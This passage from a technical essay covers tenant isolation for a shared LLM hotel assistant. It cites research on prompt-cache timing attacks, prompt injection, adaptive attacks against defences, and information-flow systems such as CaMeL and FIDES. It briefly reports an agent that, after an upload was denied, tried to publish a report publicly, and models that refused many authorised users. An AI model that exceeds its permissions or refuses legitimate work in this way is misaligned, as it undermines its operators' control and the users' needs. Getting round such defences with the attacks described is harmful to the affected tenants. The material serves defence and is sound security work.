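| Nothing | 95% | 81% |

More than 90% of tokens took fewer than ten guesses, but a few rare ones raised the average to dozens or hundreds per token. In tests on Llama 3 8B, the researchers recovered all 153 prompts in one test set, using an average of about 5,500 requests per prompt. When they knew the template, they needed 60 requests to find a person's gender, age, weight and height.

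The experiments ran on one graphics processor in a laboratory, mostly with Llama 2 13B, a model from 2023. On a public service, an attacker's guess may go to a different machine from the one holding the victim's text, and heavy traffic removes old entries from the cache. Wu and colleagues left that setting to future work. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) found that the timing difference depends on the model's size, the prompt's length, the load and the hardware, and is clearer with larger models. In some conditions a cached prompt is processed no faster than a new one.

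The attack also doesn't reveal who sent the text unless the text itself identifies the sender. A hotel assistant's prompt probably does so by including the hotel's name.

### What providers share now

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 companies that sell access to models. They distinguish caches that serve one user, everyone in an organisation, or all of a provider's customers. To test for each kind, they sent prompts made of random letters and then timed other prompts, some of which had the same opening. The timed prompts came from the same account when testing for a single user's cache, and from a second account when testing for wider sharing. The researchers reported caching only if a timing difference at least as large as the one observed would have a probability below 10⁻⁸ without caching.

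In September and October 2024, researchers detected caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache among all customers. OpenAI was one of the seven, but only for an embedding model. Its chat model GPT-4o mini shared its cache only within an organisation, as did Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. After the researchers reported their results, at least five providers made changes.

Fahey took newer measurements in November and December 2025, with one model each from OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks. Two unrelated accounts that used a provider directly showed no sign of sharing a cache, but accounts that reached the same providers through OpenRouter did share one. OpenRouter is a gateway that forwards its customers' requests under its own credential, so providers treated all those customers as one organisation. Every test prompt that one OpenRouter customer sent to Groq produced a cache hit for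 another, compared with 4.8% of prompts sent to OpenAI. The sharing stopped when customers supplied their own provider credentials.

Some providers also report the number of cached tokens in each response, so there is no need to guess from timing. Fahey reported the problem to OpenRouter, which acknowledged it and asked to see the code. He sent an invitation but did not hear back.

Like OpenRouter, the hotel vendor sends all its customers' requests to the model company under a single account, so all 200 hotels share any cache that is private to the vendor's organisation. OpenAI accepts a value called prompt_cache_key that influences which server handles a request, but Fahey warns that it only makes sharing less likely.

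Ana is a weaker attacker than Fahey's test accounts because the vendor's software writes the start of her prompt. The vendor can therefore put the text common to all hotels first, then a long random string that its code assigns to each hotel, then the hotel's own documents and the conversation. Ana's prompt can then match hotel B's only as far as the common text, which reveals nothing about B. The vendor should also withhold the cached-token count from users. If it runs its own model server, it can use a built-in separator. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) reports that the serving program vLLM has accepted a cache_salt value with each request since version 0.9.

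A semantic cache needs stricter separation. It stores finished answers and returns one when a new question has a similar meaning, so if hotels share it, Ana may receive hotel B's answer. *From Models to Services* (2026) reports that Song and colleagues demonstrated attacks on both types of cache. Each hotel should have its own semantic cache, and the system should select it using the hotel identified in the verified token.

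### The price of separate caches

Giving every customer a separate cache removes the timing signal between customers, but it also removes the savings from text they have in common. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) found that a separate cache per user increased the time to the first token by 2.3% to 8.9% for Llama 2 13B and by 8.3% to 38.9% for the larger Llama 2 70B. In one collection of chat conversations, the cache reuse rate was 7% within each user's prompts and 25% between users, so separation loses most of the benefit. Separate caches also use more memory, according to *CachePrune* (2026).

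For the hotels, the cost depends on how busy each one is. Suppose every prompt has 4,000 tokens of common text and 1,000 of its own, and the cache keeps entries long enough for each of 200 hotels to send k requests. With a shared cache, the server processes

4,000 + 200 × k × 1,000 tokens.

With separate caches, it processes the common text once for each hotel:

200 × 4,000 + 200 × k × 1,000 tokens.

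With one request per hotel, separation makes the server process nearly five times as many tokens. With ten requests per hotel it processes 40% more, and with 100 it processes 4% more. Placing the random string after the common text avoids nearly all of this extra processing, because the hotels still share the first 4,000 tokens.

SafeKV, the system from the 2025 study, tries to share more than the common text without exposing anyone's private data. It classifies cache entries by how private they look and shares only the harmless ones. *Mirage* (2026) objects that any text the classifier marks as sensitive must still be processed in full for every customer. Mistaking private text for harmless text matters more for isolation, because a classifier that takes hotel B's staff entrance code for an ordinary number will share it. Code that puts the hotel's string in a fixed place doesn't have to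 judge whether text is private.

Like caching, speculative decoding makes a model server's speed depend on content. The server drafts several tokens ahead and then checks them, and *Mirage* mentions this as another source of timing leaks. A vendor that needs to rule out all such leaks between two tenants has to give them separate model servers.

### Training on several tenants' data

Everything so far assumes that the model itself contains no tenant's data. The options AWS lists for vendors include one shared model, a different model for each price tier, and fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning trains a model further on new examples, which changes its weights, the numbers it computes with.

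Suppose the vendor trains one model on the past conversations of all 200 hotels. Let s be hotel B's share of the training data and θ(s) the resulting weights. For Ana to learn nothing about s, the replies would have to satisfy

f(r | x, θ(s)) = f(r | x, θ(s′)) for every reply r, prompt x and alternative data s′.

Leaving hotel B's data out of the context window no longer keeps it from affecting hotel A's replies, because the data has already changed θ, and θ affects every reply. A row filter has nothing to filter, and a verified token that names only hotel A doesn't help. The model may reproduce one of B's emails word for word. It may also quote prices that lean towards B's, which the vendor would find very hard to detect.

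An adapter is a small set of extra weights that the vendor trains for one tenant while leaving the shared model unchanged. In the common form known as LoRA, a large table of weights W with d rows and d columns becomes, for hotel A,

W_A = W + U_A V_A

where U_A has d rows and r columns, V_A has r rows and d columns, and r is small. With d = 5,000 and r = 10, the original table has 25 million numbers and the adapter 100,000, or 0.4% as many. Adapters for all 200 hotels together would then take less memory than one more copy of the tables they modify. Wu and colleagues cite two systems from 2023, Punica and S-LoRA, that serve many adapters on one base model, in S-LoRA's case thousands at once.

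When hotel B's data is only in U_B and V_B, it does not affect Ana's replies as long as the server loads the right adapter. The vendor's code should choose the adapter from the verified token, because letting a request name its own adapter has the same weakness as letting a tool accept a hotel number. The prompt cache must also keep adapters separate, since keys and values computed with B's weights are wrong for A and carry traces of B's data.

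Adapters also make it easier for a customer to leave. The vendor deletes hotel A's adapter, whereas removing A's influence from shared weights would mean retraining them without A's data. But a small hotel may have too few conversations to train a useful adapter, and the vendor will be tempted to pool its data with other hotels'. The vendor could instead train the shared model on conversations that its staff invent, and keep each hotel's real conversations in that hotel's search index.

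## Tracking where data may flow once the agent has read it

The controls on credentials, rows and documents limit what Ben's agent may read, but not where the data goes next. Suppose Ben asks the assistant to compare overtime at hotels A and B, and then to email B's owner about next month's rota. Both lookups are legitimate. If the email mentions what A pays its night staff, that is an onward leak, even though every control worked as designed.

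Information-flow control software attaches a flow label to each piece of data, recording which tenants it came from and who may receive it. Anything the agent produces from the data takes on the same label, and ordinary code compares the label with the recipient before a message leaves. Denning published the mathematics in 1976.

### How labels combine

Let T(x) be the set of tenants that a piece of data x came from. A person p may receive x if T(x) ⊆ E(p), where E(p) is that person's entitlement. When the agent builds something from x and y, the result carries both labels:

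T(xy) = T(x) ∪ T(y)

In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) express the rule in terms of readers instead. Each label lists the people who may read the data, and anything built from two sources may go only to people on both lists. The two versions agree here, because anyone entitled to the data of every hotel in the union may read both x and y. Reader lists can also restrict access within a hotel, for instance by keeping B's payroll from B's night manager.

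Ben's comparison of overtime has the label {A, B}.

| Recipient | Entitlement | Data from B only | Comparison of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | {A, B, C} | Yes | Yes |
| An accountant who works for both owners | {A, B} | Yes | Yes |
| B's owner | {B} | Yes | No |
| Ana | {A} | No | No |

The model's output has to inherit the labels of everything in its context window, because any of that text can influence the reply without appearing in it. Costa and colleagues mention a less strict method by Siddiqui and colleagues, which identifies the messages that influenced a reply and regenerates the reply from those alone. The new reply can carry a less restrictive label, although the choice of which messages to drop may depend on what they contain.

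Labels can also record integrity, meaning whether data came from a source the vendor trusts. A guest's comment is untrusted, and so is anything the model writes after reading it. The vendor can then forbid certain actions, such as cancelling a booking, whenever untrusted text might have prompted them.

### Label creep

A context window only gains text, so its label only grows. After the k-th tool result rₖ, the label is

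Tₖ = Tₖ₋₁ ∪ T(rₖ).

Once Ben has compared hotels A and B, the agent can't send B's owner anything, even a thank-you note, because A's payroll is still in the context. If each lookup were equally likely to concern any of his three hotels, only one context in 27 would still hold a single hotel's data after four lookups. This problem, called label creep, soon makes nearly everything too restricted to send, even though the rule is still correct.

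Starting a new context for each hotel prevents this but loses the earlier conversation. *APPA* (2026) proposes a milder version, in which the software opens a separate branch of the agent only when the agent is about to read restricted data. The restricted text stays in the branch, and the main conversation keeps its less restrictive label. Actions the branch took outside the conversation, such as sending an email, are not undone.

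### Releasing data on purpose

Some messages should cross between hotels, such as Ben's warning to B's night manager that A is full. That fact is labelled {A} and she works only for B, so somebody with authority has to release it. Security researchers call this declassification.

Ben may be allowed to read data but not to release it. He can see A's payroll because he manages A for its owner, who presumably didn't give him that access to share the payroll with a competitor. The vendor therefore needs a record of who may release what. For example, Ben might be allowed to release tonight's occupancy, while only A's owner could release the payroll.

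A sample rule in Microsoft's *Information-flow control* shows what the person approving a release should see. Before an agent posts to a group chat, the code fetches the list of members, removes those who may already read the content, and names the rest in an approval prompt. However, the rule allows the message without this comparison if no untrusted text has entered the context, on the reasoning that no attacker can then have caused the release. A hotel vendor's model can also add the payroll line by mistake, so the vendor should make the comparison for every message.

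### CaMeL: fixing the plan before reading the data

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Google DeepMind, 2025) introduces CaMeL. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that it fixes a flaw in a two-model pattern he proposed two years earlier. In his pattern, a privileged model sees the user's request and plans the work, but never reads untrusted content. A quarantined model reads that content but has no tools.

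The flaw concerns values that the quarantined model extracts. Suppose Ben writes, "Send B's owner today's arrivals. Her new address is in her last email." If someone has planted a command in that email, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address, and the privileged model will use that address without reading it.

In CaMeL, the privileged model turns the request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. For Ben it might look like this:

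```python
email   = get_last_email(sender="owner of B")
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find the new address", email)
rows    = get_arrivals()
send_email(to=address, body=rows)
```

A custom interpreter then runs the program line by line. It tags each variable with its sources and permitted readers, and passes the tags on to any values derived from it. Google DeepMind calls these tags capabilities, though unlike Hardy's capabilities they describe data and do not grant access to it. Here `address` is untrusted because it comes from `email`, and `rows` has hotel B's label.

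Before `send_email` runs, the interpreter applies that tool's policy. If the vendor already has the address for B's owner, the email goes out. Otherwise the software can ask Ben. A planted command to add A's payroll has no effect, because the program contains no step that fetches the payroll and nothing in the email can add one.

If its interpreter and policies are correct, CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text cannot add steps to the plan and that data goes only where the policies permit. It doesn't guarantee that the content is right, because a planted sentence could still lead the quarantined model to return a false figure or an empty summary.

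The design also treats the user's request as trusted. Tallam and Miller (2025) point out in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that an attacker can supply that request, for example by getting a user to paste it. In a shared service, the user may be the attacker. If Ana asks for hotel B's guest list, the privileged model will plan the lookup, so her token must not permit it.

Tallam and Miller also describe leaks through the program's behaviour. If the number of times a loop runs equals a secret number, anyone who can count the steps learns that number. If Ben's agent sent B's night manager one message for every empty room at A, she would learn how many rooms were empty by counting the messages, even if they were blank. Tallam and Miller suggest capping such loops, merging repeated calls into one, or asking the user before any action inside the loop.

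### FIDES: labels inside the agent's loop

CaMeL writes its program before any tool results arrive, which is awkward when the next step depends on one of them. FIDES, by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, keeps the ordinary agent loop, in which each step can depend on earlier results. Its planner, the code that decides what to send to the model and which tools to run, tracks a label for the whole conversation.

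Suppose Ben asks the agent to check whether A has a free room tonight and tell B's night manager yes or no. With reader labels, FIDES could handle it as follows:

1. The agent looks up A's occupancy. The result is more restricted than the conversation so far, so the planner stores it in a variable, and the model receives only the variable's name.
2. The model asks a quarantined model, which has no tools, whether the stored table shows a free room. It requires the answer to be true or false.
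3. The answer goes into a second variable, whose label records both its source, hotel A, and its type, a yes-or-no value.
4. The model calls the messaging tool with the second variable as the text. The planner replaces the name with the value, and the policy engine then checks whether the night manager may receive a yes-or-no answer derived from A's occupancy.

If the model opens the full table instead, the conversation takes on A's label, and the policy engine blocks later messages to B's staff. The type matters in step 4 because a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, too little for a payroll table or a hidden command. But that limit applies to each answer separately, and fourteen yes-or-no questions can identify any whole number below 16,384. A vendor that releases such answers therefore also has to limit how many it releases and what they are about.

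Costa and colleagues prove explicit secrecy, which means that any fixed sequence of tool calls has the same effect on public data whatever the secrets are. The guarantee does not cover what an observer can learn from which sequence the agent chose. For example, if the agent writes to the night manager only when A is full, she can infer from an evening without a message that A has free rooms.

Costa and colleagues accept this weaker property because full non-interference would in effect ban public actions after any read of secret data. *The LLMbda Calculus* argues that the weaker property fails for agents, because data and control are interchangeable in that setting and an attacker can leak data efficiently through control flow. Costa and colleagues' proof also assumes that the model is deterministic, which is not true under ordinary sampling.

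### Security and completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attacks in four simulated workplaces. Without any defence, 152 attack attempts succeeded. With its policy checks switched off, FIDES let 21 through, about as many as the best defence without a security guarantee. With the checks on, AgentDojo's scoring counted three successes, but the researchers reviewed them by hand and judged that none was a real breach, for example because the checks had blocked the action.

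The checks were expensive. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when nobody was attacking, with a simple average over the four workplaces.

| Planner | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84 |
| Ordinary agent with labels and checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 42 |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50 |

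Costa and colleagues stress that FIDES beats an ordinary agent under the same checks by eight points. A vendor deciding whether to adopt it will care more about the fall from 84% to 50%. Some of that fall is intended, because many banking tasks have the agent read a file and follow its instructions, which is also what an attacker wants. Other failures came from GPT-4o confusing variable names. With the reasoning model o1, FIDES led the ordinary agent with checks by 16 points, and its score on travel tasks rose from 41% to 68%.

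The experiment mostly tested prompt injection. The planner hid data in variables only when the data was untrusted, never because it was confidential, and the tests didn't use the yes-or-no answers. So nobody has measured how well FIDES would keep two hotels' data apart in one conversation. The labels were also unusually good, because the researchers marked as untrusted exactly the fields that the benchmark's attacks used.

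Tallam and Miller report that CaMeL completes 67% of AgentDojo's tasks. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) tested it on newly generated attacks, which succeeded 17.5% of the time with no defence and 2.5% with CaMeL. CaMeL's utility in this test was only 27.5%, while another defence, PromptArmor, let 7.5% of attacks succeed and kept utility at 90%. The percentages from this test are all multiples of 2.5, which would fit a set of 40 cases. If there were 40, CaMeL let one attack through and PromptArmor three, too few to show which defence blocks attacks better. On a selection of the original benchmark cases, no attack worked even without a defence, because the underlying model was recent.

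### Follow-up work in 2026

Later papers mostly try to recover the lost tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents. It also points out that somebody has to document the format of every tool's results in advance, because the privileged model writes code to process those results before seeing any. It describes this as a small job that a developer does once. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The privileged model writes the whole plan, including branches for what might appear, and a quarantined model reads the screenshots.

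A blocked action doesn't have to end a task if a person can approve it, so *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) counts approvals. Its measure, TCR@k, is the share of harmless tasks that the agent completes with at most k tool calls that the policy doesn't allow automatically. A planner does better if it avoids restricted data it doesn't need. For instance, Ben's agent could write the rota email before it opens A's payroll.

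*SPIDES* (2026) uses the same measure for agents that browse the web, and shows why systems have to be compared at the same level of security. One competing system needed fewer approvals, but it checked only data moving between websites, so attacks within a single site got through.

Willison quotes the CaMeL paper's admission that users have to write and maintain policies and may tire of approval prompts. A user who has already approved dozens of messages that day is unlikely to check the next one carefully. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) adds that tracking takes extra time and lacks principled rules for relaxing labels safely.

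### What has shipped

FIDES has reached products as an experimental feature. GitHub's MCP server can label the data it returns, and GitHub's command-line coding agent can enforce policies on some of that server's tools if the user turns the feature on. Microsoft also includes FIDES in its Agent Framework for Python, which lets developers add it in a few lines of code.

A hotel vendor can't rely on these versions to separate its customers. The Agent Framework has three levels of confidentiality (public, private and user identity), and mixed data takes the strictest level of its sources. Hotel A's payroll and hotel B's payroll are both "private", so a tool that accepts private data accepts either. Keeping the hotels apart requires reader lists or hotel labels, which Microsoft's separate gateway for MCP tools supports.

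The defaults need checking too. Microsoft treats unlabelled tool output as untrusted and public by default, and describes this as failing closed. That is right for integrity but not for confidentiality, where "public" is the most permissive label. If a developer forgets to label the payroll tool, a cap on confidentiality won't block its output. The vendor can change this default. GitHub's server labels content from private repositories as trusted, but a hotel vendor can't do the same for private bookings, because strangers write the comments in them.

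### Coarser separation

A vendor can avoid having to track labels by separating whatever would be risky to combine. *IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2025) gives each application its own model instance and context window. A planning model uses cleaned-up descriptions of the tools to route the user's request to the right instance. Ordinary code passes messages between instances, and the user sees a warning when a request departs from the plan.

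In tests based on an existing benchmark, attacks that tried to steal data through tools succeeded 34.4% of the time without protection and between 0% and 15.2% of the time with IsolateGPT. IsolateGPT warned users of every potential attack, so its protection depends heavily on how they respond. It completed about as many tasks as the unprotected system and added less than 30% delay in about three quarters of cases, though the delay grew with the number of tools.

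For the hotels, each tenant would have to have its own instance to keep A's and B's payrolls apart. Comparing them then means passing A's figures to another instance through a checked channel. Using one instance for payroll and another for email would put both hotels' payrolls in the same context.

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) advises against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally in one agent. An attacker can plant a command in the untrusted content that makes such an agent fetch the private data and send it out. Following this rule needs no special software. Meta's Agents Rule of Two applies the same idea by limiting an agent to two out of three such properties (covered in Willison's *Prompt injection* series, 2025).

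The hotel assistant has all three, since it reads guest records, reads strangers' comments and can send email. The vendor could remove the third by having the assistant only draft emails for Ben to send. The vendor would also have to stop the chat window from loading images from the web, because a request for an image can carry stolen data in its address, as Willison notes.

However, the rule doesn't cover Ben's onward leak, because it treats all private data as one kind. The leak also needs no untrusted content, only two hotels' data in one context and a message to somebody entitled to only one hotel's data.

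### Is the loss of usefulness too high?

Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, make the strongest case for tracking data flow despite its drawbacks. They start from the fact that a model receives rules and requests through the same channel, and offer a theorem that training alone can never guarantee a separation between the two. They propose using ordinary code to check every action before allowing it, making flow labels mandatory, and separating the component that reads untrusted text from the one that acts.

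The theorem states only that some attack succeeds "with non-zero probability", which could be far too small to matter in practice, and the proof is a sketch. The measured failures of real models are a stronger argument for enforcement outside the model.

They also ran no experiment to measure usefulness. They accept that strict labels will block some legitimate work and propose explicit, logged release to recover it. They aim to block fewer than 5% of harmless actions and lose less than 10% of task success. FIDES with GPT-4o completed about 41% fewer tasks than the undefended agent.

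A business assistant loses less usefulness from these restrictions than the benchmarks suggest, because it only needs to handle a limited range of tasks. Most requests to a hotel's assistant, for example, are about arrivals, bookings and house rules. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes a paper whose patterns deliberately prevent agents from "solving arbitrary tasks", which it describes as a good trade-off for security.

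Tenant separation also needs only part of what the experiments tested, namely the rule about who may read data. In FIDES, the heavy losses came in workplaces where untrusted text blocked later actions. Many travel tasks used tools that could run after the agent had read untrusted text, as long as no confidential data went to the wrong reader. On the travel tasks, the ordinary agent completed 73% with checks and 70% without them. Costa and colleagues note that the rule about readers doesn't prevent prompt injection by itself, but it limits the harm because a hijacked agent still can't send data to anyone the data's label excludes.

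A hotel vendor could therefore enforce the reader rule on every message and reserve the stricter rule about untrusted text for actions such as payments and cancellations. Ana would notice almost nothing, because everything in her context comes from A. The reader rule would affect Ben only when he combines data from several hotels and then writes to somebody entitled to see data from fewer of them. The travel result doesn't measure how often that happens, because none of those tasks put confidentiality at risk. The vendor can find out by running the labels with blocking switched off, which the Agent Framework allows, and counting the messages the rule would have stopped.

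## Checking what the agent says and does while it runs

Credentials, row filters and flow labels work the same way whatever the agent is trying to do. This makes them dependable, but some harmful requests pass all of them. Behavioural checks examine the agent's inputs, replies and tool calls as they happen and stop the ones that look wrong. They are needed when a request is harmful for reasons other than who may read the data.

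One such case is a mix-up between tenants whose data the user is allowed to access. If Ben's token covers hotels A and B and he asks the agent to cancel "the Haddad booking", only comparing the action with the conversation can show that the agent chose the booking at the wrong hotel.

Whether a lookup is acceptable also depends on its purpose. Ana may look up a guest's home address to post back a phone he left behind, but not to find out where an ex-partner lives, even though the row, the reader and the query are the same in both cases.

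A user can also steal data by making many reads that are each permitted. Ana is allowed to open any guest record at hotel A and normally opens about 60 a day. If the assistant reads 20,000 for her the evening before she joins a competitor, she has copied the guest list.

| Control | What makes the decision | Stops | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training in instruction priority | The agent's own model | A crude command in a booking comment | A command that looks like part of the task |
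| Input classifier | A small trained model | Wording similar to known attacks | New wording |
| Model judge | Another language model | An email of the guest list to a stranger | A payroll line that Ben's vague request seems to cover |
| Exact-match output filter | Ordinary code | A copied phone number | The same number in words |
| Tool-call policy | Ordinary code | A call that the rules forbid | A harmful use of a permitted call |
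| Approval | A person | Whatever the person notices | Whatever the person approves out of habit |

Controls that depend on a model are probabilistic, while those that run ordinary code are deterministic. Human approval fits neither category, because a person's attention changes over the day and engineers can't inspect the rule the person applies.

### Training a model to rank instructions

An instruction hierarchy is the order of priority a model learns to apply to its instructions. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes it from ordinary instruction following, which means doing what a single instruction requires.

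*IH-Challenge* (2026) presents a set of training tasks in which a lower-ranked instruction contradicts a higher-ranked one. A short program grades each reply, and reinforcement learning makes replies with good grades more likely. The paper reports that agents resist prompt injection better after this training. It also warns that a model can score well on keeping secrets by refusing almost everything. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the models that protected data almost perfectly failed four in ten authorised users, and a hotel whose agent refused too much could see similar failures.

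The order ranks roles but not tenants. The training helps against a command in a booking comment, because the comment arrives in a tool result, which ranks below Ana's request. But Ana's message and one from hotel B's manager would both have the user role, and so the same rank. If Ben asks for hotel B's figures while working on hotel A, his request conflicts with no higher-ranked instruction unless the system prompt forbids it.

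According to *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026), a model can overlook an instruction, rank two instructions wrongly, or reason correctly and still give a reply that violates their correct ranking. A vendor therefore can't confirm compliance by reading the model's reasoning.

### Classifiers and attackers who adapt

An input classifier is a model trained on examples of attacks and ordinary text. It scores each new text, and the software blocks any that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more genuine comments from guests.

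Developers usually test such defences on a fixed list of known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who could revise each attempt after seeing how the defence responded. Some attackers were programs with a lot of computing power, and others were people in an online contest with more than 500 participants. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences, although most had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero.

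| Defence against prompt injection | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Extra markers or a repeat of the user's request | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate detectors | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | A separate detector | 71% |
| MELON | A second run without the user's request, which flags tool calls that recur | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the design |

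On the fixed attacks, the success rate had been as low as 1% for the defences in the first row and 2% for MetaSecAlign. Nasr and colleagues warn that the percentages are not comparable between defences, because they tested each one under the conditions of its original paper.

The figures also overstate what a stranger could do with a booking comment. The automated attacks received the detector's score after each attempt, which the hotel vendor would not reveal. The human contestants had less information, but an attack counted as successful if any one of hundreds of people succeeded. The study shows that a working attack almost always existed, but a given attacker might not find it. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

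Tests on newer models show the same pattern. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), fixed attacks on seven web-browsing agents succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks. When attackers could revise their attacks over up to 64 attempts per task, the rates rose to 31% for Claude Sonnet 5, 65% for GPT-5.5 and 79% to 95% for the other five. Sonnet 5's rate was 8% when the attacker wanted it to change something in an application and 41% when the goal was only to alter its answer. This matters for the hotel vendor because a check on tool calls won't catch a false answer.

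*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) found that agents were less resistant to attacks from stronger models, so a defence can weaken without any change on the vendor's side. However, one version of the attack succeeded in only 6 of 80 scenarios, with up to 25 attempts at each, against Gemini Flash 3.6 with its provider's extra defences.

Combining several defences reduces the number of people who get through. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analyses a contest in which about 98% of active players beat the simplest challenge and 34% beat the hardest, which involved getting private performance reviews past role-based access rules. The 98% is inflated because only players who had solved at least one challenge counted as active. The 34% understates the risk because a fifth of those players never opened the hardest challenge.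 Of the 170 who did, 74 (44%) solved it.

### Another model as judge

A model judge reads an agent's proposed actions and decides whether to allow them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one for a coding agent. Some harmless actions, such as reading files, skip the judge. For the rest, the judge first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and is tuned to block when in doubt. If it decides to block, it reconsiders the action with step-by-step reasoning.

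The judge receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes the agent's explanations, so the agent can't argue for its own action, and removes tool results because planted commands would appear there. A booking comment that hijacks the hotel assistant therefore never reaches the judge directly.

The same choice limits what the judge can detect. Suppose Ben writes, "Send B's night team whatever they need for the weekend," and the agent drafts a note that includes A's payroll line. The judge receives the note's text but no record that the line came from hotel A. The vendor could add the flow label to the judge's input.

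Even then the judge would have to decide whether "whatever they need" covers the line. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its judge recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented.

The full process wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out and 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate for these could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

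Test results for the judge depend heavily on the test cases. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an 81% miss rate in an independent test on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, partly because many risky file edits never went to the judge. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models with the judge switched on. But the testers had optimised those attacks against an older model, so the test did not cover attackers who adapt.

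### Filters that match exact text

An exact-match output filter is code that searches each reply for protected strings. If hotel B's guest has the phone number 01632 960142 and a reply to Ana contains it, the code replaces the reply with a refusal. This works however the attacker persuaded the model to include the number. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an adaptive attacker eventually broke every defence that relied on the model to protect itself, while a filter in application code had no leaks in 15,000 attacks.

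Code can ignore spaces and punctuation, but it can't anticipate every way the model might disguise a number. The model might write the digits as words, translate them, or say that the number is the same as another guest's except for the last digit. If the model paraphrases a complaint, the code has no fixed string to match.

A refusal can also reveal the secret. Suppose the filter protects the four-digit code for B's staff entrance, and Ana asks the assistant to list the numbers from 0000 to 4999. If it refuses, the code is in that range. By halving the range each time, she can find the code in at most 14 requests, so the software should lock the session after a few refusals.

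Fan, Nie and Dai (2026), in *Harness-MU*, combine a filter with other controls for an agent that serves several people at once:

1. Code works out from the declared policy which protected items each user may receive.
2. A planning model prepares guidance for the reply to each user, such as sharing the item or declining politely.
3. A separate model call writes each user's reply without the other users' conversation.
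4. Code searches the reply for protected strings that this user may not have, and replaces the whole reply if it finds one.

They used the access scenarios of Yang and colleagues, with privacy and utility scores as defined there (shown here out of 100).

| Model | Privacy, single agent | Privacy, new design before the filter | Privacy after the filter | Utility, single agent | Utility, new design |
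|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 92.6 | 93.2 | 100 | 59.7 | 98.9 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 100 | 99.8 | 100 | 71.5 | 99.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.0 | 93.9 | 100 | 69.7 | 99.1 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 99.5 | 98.9 | 100 | 25.7 | 58.9 |

Separating the users' conversations greatly improved utility but barely changed privacy. The separate calls still leaked protected strings to unauthorised users, which suggests that the calls still received those strings. The filter accounts for nearly all the gain in privacy.

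The perfect scores follow from the design, because the filter and the privacy score check for the same strings. Neither would catch a paraphrase. Fan and colleagues used one fixed model as the attacker and left stronger adaptive attackers to future work. The design makes at least one model call per user in every round, which increases token use, but the calls run in parallel and the DeepSeek version finished 11% sooner than the single agent.

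In Ana's session, hotel B's data should never reach the context window, so a filter should have nothing to stop. It is still useful as an alarm, because if it finds a phone number from B's data in a reply to Ana, an earlier control has failed and the vendor should investigate. However, the filter needs a list of every hotel's protected values, which the vendor has to guard as carefully as the database. The filter also needs an exception for guests who have given the same number to both hotels.

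### Rules on tool calls

A policy engine is a program that compares each tool call with written rules before the call runs. Cedar and Open Policy Agent are two widely used ones. In Cedar, the hotel vendor's rules might include these:

```cedar
permit (principal, action == Action::"read_booking", resource)
when { resource.hotel == principal.session_hotel };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"export_guests", resource)
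unless { context.owner_approved };
```

Cedar rejects any call that no rule permits, and a forbid rule overrides every permit. AWS re:Post's *Secure your AI agents on AWS part 2* applies this to each tool behind an agent's gateway. The vendor's software must take `session_hotel` and `owner_approved` from records that the model cannot change.

In the SANS and AWS guidance, Rittenhouse and Johnson call rejecting tool calls by default the most critical pattern for securing agents, and write that "the model is never the control." Help Net Security adds that this pattern keeps working when someone has poisoned the prompt or the model misbehaves.

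Rejection by default also deals with agents that look for another route when denied permission, as *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes they do by design. Anthropic describes an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. A list of permitted calls would block that attempt without anyone having to forbid the site in advance.

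The rules can be weaker if a model writes them. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) describes Progent, a policy engine whose rules a language model can update during a task. Progent's developers attacked this update step and reported attack success rates of about 0.5% to 4.2%. Hotel staff can write the rules once instead, which removes the step.

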